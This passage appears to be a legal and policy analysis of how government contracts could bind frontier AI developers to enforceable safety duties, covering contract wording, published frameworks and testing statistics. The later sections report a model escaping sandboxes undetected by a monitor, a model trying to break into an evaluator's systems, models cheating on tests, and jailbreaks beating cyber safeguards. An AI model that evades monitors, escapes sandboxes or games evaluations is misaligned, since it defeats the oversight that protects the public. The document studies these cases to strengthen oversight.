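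A small reseller may well have no leverage over a frontier developer, but the government often has some. The Pentagon negotiated directly with Anthropic in 2025 over an agreement worth up to $200 million. The coalition itself suggested that GSA negotiate government terms with the leading developers and publish a list of those that had accepted. GSA would then bargain once, and every reseller could rely on the result.

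Until such a list exists, an agency can require a developer undertaking, which is a promise that the developer makes directly to the government. In the fictional purchase, it could read:

> The developer promises the agency that it will deliver the reports and records that this clause requires, keep a risk owner in post, and suspend the function whenever paragraph 5 requires it. The contractor submits this undertaking, signed by the developer, with its offer.

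The contracting officer should sign it too, and the text should state what the developer receives in return, since a court may not enforce a promise given for nothing. The reseller would remain responsible for delivering the service and passing on notices. If the developer refuses to sign, the agency finds out before award, when it can still choose another model. Requiring the signature might reduce the number of bidders, as the suppliers predict. The agency should probably drop the requirement for a word processor with a writing assistant, but when a model can run attack tools on a network, a developer's refusal to promise anything is useful information about the offer.

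### Tillipman's argument against regulation by contract

The institutional objection would apply even if every developer were willing to sign. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, calls the current approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) draws on a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

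In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI service contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic challenged the decisions in court. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the designation. By March 2, it had amended the terms after a public backlash, and its chief executive announced the changes on social media.

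Tillipman concludes from this that a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a rule that one vendor accepts may not apply to the next. The parties can also rewrite the contract in a few days without a public process. Its legal force depends on details that outsiders may not know. Much of the reporting suggested that the Pentagon used "other transactions", agreements outside the FAR, which don't come with the usual system for resolving disputes unless the parties add one. Tillipman adds that when the government and a vendor disagree about a term's meaning, the government usually acts on its own reading first. The vendor may win some money months or years later, but it can't undo what the government has already done.

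She was writing about limits that a vendor places on the government. Framework duties bind the developer instead, which makes the last point less serious. An agency that thinks a developer has broken its promise can stop using the model or withhold payment without waiting for a court, though it might choose not to.

Her other points still apply, and the change of direction adds a new problem. If the agency waives a safeguard because it needs the model urgently, outsiders the model puts at risk have no right to object, and the public might never find out.

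The buyer may even want weaker safeguards than the developer does. In his memo, Hegseth asked for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". GSA's March draft included a similar civilian provision, which would bar models from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The Coalition for Government Procurement asked whether this would cover a model's refusal to explain how to build a weapon, a refusal that a safety framework would normally call for. If an administration can use contracts to strengthen a developer's safeguards, it can also use them to remove those safeguards.

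The best reply is to use a standard public clause instead of a private bargain. GSA's clause went through two rounds of comments and a public listening session. During that process, Tillipman proposed a test for which records reveal how the government works, and the final text contains a very similar one. Will reported that she was "obviously thrilled" with that part, so she evidently doesn't object to every new duty in a federal contract. Protecting the buyer's own data is an ordinary purpose of procurement.

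A standard clause is still less permanent than a statute. GSA put its clause into force before starting the formal rulemaking and can rescind it. It would also be hard to publicly debate the terms for classified work, where some of the most capable models are used.

### The statutory alternative

Americans for Responsible Innovation outlined a possible federal statute in its August 2026 blueprint. The statute would cover any developer that has started training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would have to meet the standards whether or not they sold anything to the government.

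A regulator would set minimum standards for every framework and revise them on a fixed cycle. It could change the technical requirements as the science improved, but could never lower the required margin of safety. Government teams would test the models, while a separate team examined each company's safety practices, much as Federal Reserve staff supervise the largest banks. Testing can show that a model has crossed a threshold and the developer has done nothing, while an examination can show that the developer never ran the test.

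The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint also includes a safeguard against officials misusing their power. In an emergency, the government could stop a company from developing or using a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An agency can end a contract for convenience without proving any such harm.

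The statute would cover models a developer uses only internally, which is perhaps its largest difference from a contract. The group argues that these models can reach dangerous capabilities before any version is public. Companies would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research they had automated, and report a major change within four business days. The reports would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety and oversight.

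The blueprint would clearly protect the public better than a set of separate purchase contracts. But it is a proposal, and it depends on Congress to pass a law and fund expert examiners. When the group published it in August, Congress was still weighing a long list of competing measures, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published their own plans. The blueprint would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

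An agency that needs a model this year has to sign a contract, and leaving out the safety duties won't make a statute arrive sooner. Including them might delay a statute if officials could cite their contracts as proof that the problem was under control. But a few years of test reports and disputed deadlines would give Congress better evidence about which duties work. Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to see no conflict, since it had asked the White House three months earlier to make evaluation a condition of federal contracts. A drafter can reduce the overlap by ending a contract duty when a federal law imposes one at least as strict.

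### How far one purchase can reach

Drafters who use contracts to fill part of the gap will be tempted to make them cover as much as a statute would. For example, an agency buying one chatbot might require the developer to test all its models, including those it uses only for research. Whether the agency can require this depends partly on who imposes the term and under what authority.

Presidents usually base government-wide rules for contractors on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949. The act is meant to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying goods and services, and it lets the president set policies for that purpose. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld President Carter's order that large contractors follow his wage and price guidelines. The court required the order to have a sufficiently close connection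 to economy or efficiency, and found one because lower inflation would probably reduce what the government paid.

Litigation over COVID-19 vaccines made the test much harder to satisfy. In September 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to add a contract clause requiring contractors to follow federal safety guidance, which included vaccinating their staff. The rule covered some employees who did no government work but shared a building with people who did. The administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would perform better.

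Three federal appeals courts rejected that argument at a preliminary stage:

- In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit distinguished between a general health rule and an agency's ordinary power to specify the features and qualities of what it buys.
- In *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), the Fifth Circuit worried that the same reasoning would let a president order contractors' employees to lose weight.
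- In *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), the Sixth Circuit read the act as a law about making the government's purchasing efficient, which did not extend to making contractors themselves more efficient.

The Ninth Circuit sided with the government in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), but it vacated the decision after Biden withdrew the rule. The Supreme Court never settled the question. Courts later split again over a $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees. The Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that the wage requirement exceeded the president's power, while the Fifth Circuit upheld it in 2025.

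A presidential order requiring every AI contractor to follow a safety framework across its whole business would invite the same challenge. The government could argue that safer developers are more reliable suppliers, but that closely resembles the argument about healthier employees. Palantir has already raised a related objection to GSA's clause, claiming the agency has no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule.

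A single agency that negotiates a term for its own purchase is in a stronger position, because it is using its ordinary power to decide what it needs. It still has limits. Under federal competition law, a solicitation may restrict bidders only as far as the agency's needs require, and a company that thinks a term goes too far can protest before award. The more closely a duty relates to the product, the easier it is to defend:

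| Duty | Connection to the agency's purchase |
|---|---|
| Test the supplied model and suspend a function if the safeguards fail | Direct, because agency staff use that function |
| Protect the supplied model's weights | Fairly direct, because a thief could study the model for weaknesses and use them against the agency |
| Test a new model during training | Direct only if the model will replace the supplied one |
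| Report on models the developer uses only internally | Weak, unless they help to run or modify the agency's service |
| Pause the training of unrelated models | Very weak |

The fictional clause stays in the first two rows, except for its tests of successor models, which the laboratory runs only before those models enter the agency's service. A developer could volunteer a commitment about its other models, and the agency could accept it without requiring it of every bidder. But if the developer keeps its most dangerous model in-house, the clause will probably not cover it, and the agency could receive every report on time and still know nothing about that model.

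## What wording can support a finding of breach

A contract can cover the right model and still not bind the developer to anything. If the filter blocks 91% of attack requests and the function stays on, the agency has to persuade a board of contract appeals that the developer broke a promise, and the board will start with how the contract words that promise.

### The legal test

Under the usual test, from section 33 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a contract's terms are certain enough if a tribunal can use them to decide whether someone has broken the contract and what remedy to give. The *Restatement* is a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a private group whose work courts often follow.

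The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the boards, applied this test in *Ace-Federal Reporters v. Barram* (2000). GSA had put several court-reporting companies on a schedule, and agencies were supposed to buy transcripts only from those companies unless they obtained a waiver. Some agencies bought elsewhere without one. The government denied making an enforceable promise, but the court found that it had made one because the schedule limited where agencies could buy.

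In *Ridge Runner Forestry v. Veneman* (2002), the same court reached the opposite result. The Forest Service had agreed only to consider a company when it needed fire engines, and the company had to send them only if it was willing and able. The court held that neither side had promised anything. Lawyers call this an illusory promise, and a developer makes the same kind of promise when it says it "may consider" pausing deployment.

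The agency also has the burden of proof. In *Lisbon Contractors v. United States* (1987), the Federal Circuit required the government to justify ending a contract for the contractor's default, so the developer wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Rules, standards and choices

For a drafter, it helps to sort promises by what the board would have to decide:

| Kind of wording | Example | What the board has to decide |
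|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | "The filter must block at least 95% of Test Set B." | Whether the laboratory's result reached 95% |
| Standard | "The developer must make reasonable efforts to block attack requests." | Whether a reasonable developer would have done more |
| Promisor's choice | "The developer may strengthen the filter if it sees fit." | Almost nothing |

Some phrases are hard to classify as either a standard or a free choice. "As appropriate" could be a standard, because a board can ask what a reasonable developer would have found appropriate. "As the developer deems appropriate" is much closer to a free choice. Even then, the developer normally has to act in good faith. Section 228 of the Restatement also favors a reasonable-person test when a duty depends on one party's satisfaction and such a test is practicable. A board might extend that reasoning to a developer's view of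 what is appropriate, but an agency would be unwise to count on that.

The verb also affects whether a duty is binding. The codified FAR defines "shall" and "must" as mandatory and "may" as permissive. It defines "should" as an expected course of action that someone can depart from when it doesn't suit the circumstances. A developer that "should" test every successor could therefore skip a test and argue that the update was too small to matter.

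The Supreme Court read "shall" as a requirement in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016). A statute provided that the Department of Veterans Affairs "shall" reserve certain contracts for veteran-owned small businesses. The department thought it could stop once it had met its yearly goals. The Court unanimously held that it could not, and contrasted "shall" with the "may" in neighboring provisions.

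The FAR's definitions apply to a contract that includes the standard definitions clause, but a commercial contract may not include it. In that case, the drafter can add a line defining the three words. The fictional clause uses the present tense, as in "the developer suspends the function". A real clause should use "must", so that nobody can argue the sentence only describes what usually happens.

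### Can a tribunal enforce vague language?

A court can find breach of a vague term and award damages, as *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing* (1979) shows. Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer brand, agreed to pay the seller a royalty on each barrel and promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high. It then cut Ballantine's advertising and closed distribution centers, and sales collapsed. The Second Circuit held that Falstaff didn't have to ruin itself for the brand, but did have to give fair weight to Ballantine's sales and had failed to do so. The seller's side recovered damages, which the trial court had estimated from the sales of comparable beers.

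Courts will even supply a promise the parties left out. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), an agent had the exclusive right to market a fashion designer's name but had not expressly promised to do any work. New York's highest court implied a duty to make reasonable efforts, because otherwise the deal would have made no sense. Section 204 of the Restatement, the subject of Speidel's *Restatement Second. Omitted Terms and Contract Method*, lets a court fill a gap in an otherwise sufficient contract with a reasonable term. If a contract required a safety report but gave no due date, the board would probably allow a reasonable time.

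But a promise of "best efforts" doesn't always support a finding of breach. In *Kevin M. Ehringer Enterprises v. McData Services* (2011), the Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, refused to enforce a promise to use best efforts to promote, market and sell a product, because the contract set no goal for measuring those efforts. The standard clause in federal cost-reimbursement contracts requires the contractor to use its best efforts to finish within the estimated cost, and a contractor that tries properly but runs out of money has not breached it.

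"Reasonable" is easier to apply when the contract or the law supplies a comparison. Under the FAR's cost rules, for instance, a cost is reasonable if it doesn't exceed what a prudent person in a competitive business would pay. Boards apply that rule regularly, because they can look at market prices and other contractors' practices. But there are only a few frontier developers, and much of their safety work is secret, so an agency would have little evidence to show what a reasonable developer would have done about a filter.

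Aspirational language is weaker still. In 2017, the Ninth Circuit called Hewlett-Packard's ethics code "inherently aspirational" and held that the chief executive's violations of it didn't turn the company's statements about the code into securities fraud. The case wasn't about a contract, but a board could take a similar view of a sentence about a developer's hopes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) an "aspirational north star". A contracting officer should accept that description and treat them as a goal rather than a commitment.

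In the first draft of the fictional clause, the developer promised to take "timely and proportionate steps" where appropriate. Under these cases, if it had done nothing after a score of 57, the agency would have had a fair chance of proving breach, much as Ballantine's seller did. But the developer built a filter that stopped 91% of attacks, so it would probably win.

### Why parties choose broad standards anyway

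Two law professors, Robert Scott and George Triantis, explain the appeal of vague terms in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006). Parties can spend money on precise wording before they sign, or they can save that money and leave a court to work out the details if they ever have a dispute. Most contracts never reach a court, so the second cost may never arise. In simple form, the comparison is

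expected cost = cost of drafting + chance of a dispute × cost of resolving it

Suppose, using invented figures, that a fixed rule costs $80,000 to negotiate and $20,000 to enforce in a dispute, while a standard costs $10,000 to negotiate and $370,000 to enforce, most of it for experts. The fixed rule is cheaper only if the chance of a dispute is above 20%, so an agency that buys one small service from a supplier it trusts might sensibly choose the standard.

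If 40 contracts shared the same wording and divided the drafting costs, the fixed rule would be cheaper whenever the chance of dispute exceeded 0.5% per contract. This favors a government-wide clause over negotiating each contract separately.

Scott and Triantis also point out that a judge applying a standard already knows what happened, while the drafters of a fixed rule have to guess which facts will matter. This argument is serious for frontier AI because by 2029 a board might know that Test Set A was too easy, or that identity checks did far more good than filters.

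The agency needs a response within 30 days of a bad test, and a ruling in 2029 would not protect anyone in the meantime. Even then, if nobody had misused the model, the board could not tell whether the safeguards were adequate or the agency was lucky. Damages paid to the agency would not compensate a hospital whose network an attacker had broken into with the model's help.

Scott and Triantis see room for combining precise and vague terms in a contract, with the precise terms limiting a court's discretion in applying the vague ones. In the fictional purchase, the developer could owe four listed safeguards plus any further step that a reasonable provider would take. The agency could prove cheaply that a listed safeguard was missing, and would need experts only to prove that a reasonable provider would have done more.

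### Ambiguity and strict compliance

A sentence can look precise and still have two reasonable meanings. If nothing else settles which one applies, tribunals generally read the sentence against the party that wrote it. The government drafts most federal contracts, so this rule usually helps contractors. In *United States v. Seckinger* (1970), the government had drafted a clause that made a contractor responsible for damage caused by the contractor's negligence, and it argued that the clause also covered losses from the government's own negligence. The Supreme Court refused to read the clause that broadly.

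Under *Beacon Construction v. United States* (1963), a bidder that sees a glaring problem in the text, such as an obvious contradiction, has to ask about it before award and can't save it for later use. A contracting officer should therefore invite questions about each safety duty and keep the written answers, which can later show what both sides understood.

If the agency attaches the developer's own framework to the contract and requires the developer to follow it, the developer wrote any unclear words, so the rule that ambiguity is interpreted against the drafter should favor the agency. A board might hesitate to apply the rule, since the agency chose to attach the text and the rule is a last resort. Still, if the agency rewrites the framework in its own words, it bears the risk of any unclear wording.

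Once the meaning is clear, the government can normally insist on strict compliance. The developer can't substitute something it considers just as good, so 91% doesn't satisfy a requirement of 95%. Courts make an exception for waste. In *Granite Construction v. United States* (1992), the Army Corps of Engineers made a contractor replace lock and dam seals that didn't meet the specification. The Federal Circuit agreed that the government can generally demand strict compliance, but held that the Corps should not have required a very expensive replacement when the original seals were adequate for their purpose.

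A developer could try the same argument about its filter. It would have to show that 91% was adequate and that reaching 95% would be wasteful, which is hard if it could reach 95% by adjusting a setting. The drafter can make the argument harder by stating that 95% is the minimum for safe use. Strict compliance also limits the agency, which can't reject a filter that blocks exactly 95% just because an engineer has since decided that 98% would be better.

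### How published frameworks are worded

Read with these rules in mind, the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave twelve frameworks are partly a finding about grammar. Their method marks down "we may consider" compared with "we will". Researchers gave each framework a score from 0 to 100% on every criterion, and two colleagues reviewed the scores for consistency. The overall median of 18% hides large differences between subjects:

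| Subject | Median | Highest company | Best practice on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The frameworks are weakest on the numerical standards a contract most needs. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative capability thresholds. None scored above 10% on having a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. A drafter won't find a figure like the 95% in the fictional clause in a published framework.

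Companies did better on procedures. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or deploy a model. But a clear procedure can still leave the company free to choose the outcome, and no company scored above 50% for its commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short. Under xAI's framework, for instance, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". This wording would be very hard to breach because "may" permits a shutdown without requiring one, and both adjectives are undefined.

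Two companies loosened their wording while Stelling and colleagues were doing their research. xAI's February 2025 draft committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August the text read "we may notify". Google DeepMind's framework first stated that the company's safety case "will be updated" through further testing, and the next version changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". The researchers acknowledge that neither company's practice necessarily changed. But a contracting officer could have enforced the earlier wording and would struggle to enforce the later wording.

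The study has several limits. It measured whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good, so a company could earn a high mark for clearly stating a threshold that was far too high. The scores also involve judgment. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessment, which also considered companies' conduct and research, put Google DeepMind well ahead. And SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third with 24%.

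Some of the texts are also out of date. Anthropic's score is for the policy it replaced in February 2026. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices fit California and EU law. Its wording isn't necessarily firmer. Under the framework, OpenAI's risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". This probably means that OpenAI can assess a model at any stage, but if a contract included only that sentence, the company could skip a stage without breaching the contract.

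Stelling and colleagues conclude that today's frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to holding them to account. This fits Scott and Triantis' account of vague terms, in which a judge fills in the details later, except that a framework usually has no judge to do this.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is a useful test because OpenAI's text, its explanation and its critics' reading are all public. The disputed words are in a table in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), where one column describes the risks of a model with "high" cyber capability and the next lists the safeguards.

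The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use of the model inside OpenAI. It attaches no other condition. The risk column describes two dangers. The model could help people carry out more cyberattacks, and a model with high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could get around OpenAI's own controls.

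The Midas Project relied on the safeguards column. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, already contained the company's narrower reading, which applies the risk column's autonomy condition to the safeguards column too. OpenAI wrote there that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. Protection against misalignment makes more sense as an answer to the second danger, which depends on autonomy, than to the first. Another table in the framework requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a high capability in any tracked area. If high cyber capability alone were enough to require those safeguards, the table's requirement would add less for cyber models, though it would still matter for models with other dangerous capabilities.

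The Midas Project's reading is simpler because it takes the column of requirements as written. Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. If a contract had attached the framework, a board that found both readings reasonable could have resolved the doubt against OpenAI because OpenAI wrote the framework.

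The autonomy condition would have caused trouble even if everyone had accepted it, because OpenAI had no robust test for it. The company also had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the high cyber level, but it applied the cyber safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require the protection. A contract should specify what the developer must do if a test is inconclusive, because otherwise the developer can choose.

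OpenAI monitored its internal use of the model by reviewing the activity afterwards, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the duty applied, that admission would have been strong evidence of breach. The only remaining defense might have been that the internal use wasn't "large-scale", a term with no numerical threshold.

Under the framework, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a high-capability model before deploying it. The system card also shows how little that wording helps in judging whether OpenAI complied. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning tactics that work across many requests, against one layer of the cyber safeguards. They submitted 21, of which six worked on all the test requests. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. On a deliberately difficult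 test, the monitor caught 78% of the dangerous user prompts and 89% of the dangerous responses.

OpenAI concluded that it had sufficiently minimized the remaining risk, because attackers would also have to get past account monitoring and other defenses. An agency's expert could draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, and both conclusions would be consistent with the framework.

The dispute has no known outcome. Nolan reports that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and a general web search in early December found no announced penalty.

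A related disagreement followed in July, when Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and the Midas Project's founder as saying that a model in use inside OpenAI appeared to have reached the "critical" cyber level, one above "high". At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Although "halt" is a firm verb, OpenAI decides when the halt ends because it judges whether its own specification is adequate.

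In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical level. OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, but continued some Astra training under its strictest controls. This may well have been responsible. Whether it was a "halt" depends on whether "might have reached" counts as reaching, which is unclear from the framework's table.

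The August announcement also contains a rule that is almost ready for a contract. When OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the responsible teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". The rule already has a clear event, a deadline and an action, so a drafter would only have to replace "expected to" with "must" and require a log.

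### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight.

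The Accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the phrase "morally binding", and Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Under section 21 of the Restatement, parties can prevent a promise from becoming a contract by showing that they don't intend it to have legal effect. A company that missed a deadline would therefore probably not be in breach of contract.

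An agency could still copy the Accord's commitments into a contract, and some would work better than others. The promise to hire outside auditors by December 31, which Stan reported, is the easiest to check:

| Commitment | What an official could check | What the reported terms leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | Date and signatures on the agreement | What the auditor examines, and with what access |
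| Put internal controls in place | Whether the company has written any down | Which controls are enough |
| Provide board oversight | Whether the board has assigned the task | What the board must review |

A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a one-page agreement on December 31, so meeting it would show only that the company had an auditor.

A promise of internal controls means little until someone specifies which controls are enough. If a contract required a developer to meet minimum standards that did not yet exist, the agency would have no basis for finding a breach. A court can supply a missing delivery date under section 204, but it is unlikely to write AI safety controls. An agency that can't wait for official standards should attach its own interim requirements to the contract and replace them by signed amendment once those standards appear.

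### Five rewrites

The phrases below come from published frameworks and OpenAI's August announcement. The numbers in the rewrites are illustrative, and an agency's experts would have to choose real ones. The second rewrite keeps a standard to cover cases that drafters can't list in advance.

| Original phrase | Problem | Enforceable rewrite | Proof of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May consider" a pause (several frameworks) | The developer can consider it and do nothing | "The developer must suspend the function if the contracting officer has not accepted all four safeguard records within 30 days of the report's date." | Acceptance records and the agency's login data |
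| "As appropriate" (several frameworks) | No minimum, and nobody named to judge | "The developer must maintain the four listed safeguards and take any further step that a reasonable provider of the same service would take." | A missing record for the four; expert evidence for the rest |
| "Sufficiently minimize" the risk (OpenAI) | The same test results support opposite conclusions | "The filter must block at least 95% of Test Set B. In 200 hours of testing, the laboratory must find no jailbreak that works on more than 5 of the 50 listed requests." | The laboratory's report |
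| "May be updated if deemed necessary" (Google DeepMind, quoted by Stelling and colleagues) | The developer decides whether an update is necessary | "The developer must deliver an updated safety case within 20 business days after each incident, failed safeguard test or change of model." | The date of the event and the date of delivery |
| "Expected to pause the activity" (OpenAI) | An expectation, with no record | "The developer must stop the session within 30 minutes of the alert unless a reviewer has recorded, with reasons, that the alert was false." | The alert log and the session log |

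## Whether a capability threshold can serve as an acceptance test

A board can easily apply a rule such as "at least 50 of the 100 tasks" because the difficult part, measuring the model's capability, is left to the test. But if one laboratory would score a model at 38 and another would score it at 57, whether the contracting officer could prove a breach would depend mainly on which laboratory the agency had hired.

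### What the trigger needs from the test

Each test must use the same tasks and give the model the same tools and effort. The test also needs a scoring rule, and a second laboratory should be able to get about the same result. The fictional clause fixes the version of Test Set A, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget, but it doesn't specify how to combine several attempts at a task into one result.

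Suppose the laboratory makes five attempts at each task, and the model has a 30% chance of success each time. The expected score is 30 out of 100 if only the first attempt counts, about 16 if the model must succeed at least three times, and about 83 if one success is enough. For hacking, one success is usually the right standard, because an attacker who fails can often try again. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that testers should measure reliability as well as accuracy. A report that lists every attempt lets the reader calculate both measures.

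The contract also needs a rule for counting refusals. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without alerting the monitor in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those as failed escapes would lower the figure to about 16%. Excluding refusals makes sense if the test is meant to measure what the model can do, because a user with a good jailbreak may get past them.

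Reproducing a result is harder with a hosted model than with a physical product. NAAIMES is a network of public institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that a model's answers can vary even when the tester sets its randomness to zero, and that two hosting services may run the same model with materially different capabilities. Testers should keep full logs and record the model version, host, test code and settings.

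With those records, a second laboratory can rescore the original answers and should get the same total. If it runs the model again, the total will differ somewhat. In the worst case, where the model has a 50% chance of passing each task, two correctly conducted runs on the same 100 tasks would differ by more than 14 points about one time in 20. The contract should allow for that difference when the model is rerun, but require an exact match when the original answers are rescored.

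Models can also cheat, for example by looking up answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment. In one cyber test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Cheating normally inflates a score. In a hacking test, however, breaking into the laboratory's systems is itself evidence of the capability, so the report should describe the incident even if the laboratory discards the result.

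Official standards for such testing are mostly voluntary or still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and asked procurement specialists, among others, to comment. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a NIST program announced in July tests models on unseen data, but starts with models that interpret images.

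For chemistry, an agency could now consider DualChem, a held-out test of 600 questions. Scale AI built it with NIST's AI center, which has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

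The international guidance is less useful for Test Set A because it leaves the special problems of testing AI agents to other documents and doesn't cover how to interpret results. An agency can copy the guidance's record-keeping rules but still has to choose the hacking tasks and the trigger value.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. A tester might rewrite the instructions, add tools, give the model more computing power for each task, let several copies work together, or train it further on similar tasks. If the tester makes little effort, the score will probably be too low. A model that broke into the practice network but reported its answer in the wrong format would score zero, the same as a model that could not begin the task.

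*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's work on certain agentic tasks, in which changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version did. It concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is a claim about a test configuration. A contract that specifies the model version but not the elicitation effort may therefore omit the more important detail.

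How much effort elicitation requires depends on who might misuse the model. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer's framework 75% on this point because it tied elicitation to the resources of plausible attackers and listed specific techniques, but they wanted more detail, such as how much computing power the developer would use for extra training. In the fictional purchase, the likely attacker is someone with an agency account, perhaps an intruder with a stolen password. That person could try different prompts for weeks but couldn't retrain a model on the developer's servers. The laboratory can therefore skip the extra training, unless the agency also wants to know what someone who stole the weights could do.

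The laboratory shouldn't tune its prompts on the tasks it will later score. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, since prompts that suit those tasks can make the model look more capable than it is. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. In Test Set A, that would leave 20 to 30 tasks to score, which is too few, so the agency should pay for a separate practice set instead.

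### What a score of 46 proves

Suppose the laboratory does all of this well and the model solves 46 of the 100 tasks. If the tasks are independent and represent the kinds of attack the agency cares about, the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. With 46 of 100, the interval runs from roughly 36% to 56%. The score is below the trigger, but the model might still be able to solve more than half of all such tasks. With 460 of 1,000, the interval is only about 43% to 49%, so there is much less doubt that the model is below the trigger.

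The contract can require the response when the score itself (the point estimate) reaches 50%, when the upper end of the interval does, or only when the lower end does. The table shows how these rules treat a model that could solve 55% of all such tasks and one that could solve 45%. The first figure in each cell is for a 100-task test and the second is for a 1,000-task test.

| Rule | Lowest score that meets the trigger | Chance of missing the 55% model | Chance of triggering on the 45% model |
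|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 50; 500 | 13%; under 1% | 18%; under 1% |
| Upper end reaches 50% | 41; 470 | Under 1%; under 1% | 82%; 11% |
| Lower end reaches 50% | 60; 531 | 82%; 11% | Under 1%; under 1% |

With a result of 46 out of 100, the model meets the trigger under the upper-end rule but not under the other two. With 460 out of 1,000, it is below the trigger under all three rules.

The choice of rule determines who bears the risk of an uncertain test result. Under the upper-end rule, the developer does, because it must add safeguards unless the test shows that the model is below 50%. Under the lower-end rule, the agency and anyone the model might harm bear the risk. Even the score of 57 in the laboratory's March 1 report would not trigger the safeguards, because its interval starts at about 47%.

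The choice of rule also affects whether the developer benefits from a larger test. Under the upper-end rule, the developer of the 45% model could cut its risk of an unnecessary response from 82% to 11% by paying for 1,000 tasks. Under the lower-end rule, the developer of the 55% model would be better off with a small test, which would usually fail to flag the model. This is a good reason to prefer the upper-end rule when the developer has a say in the size of the test.

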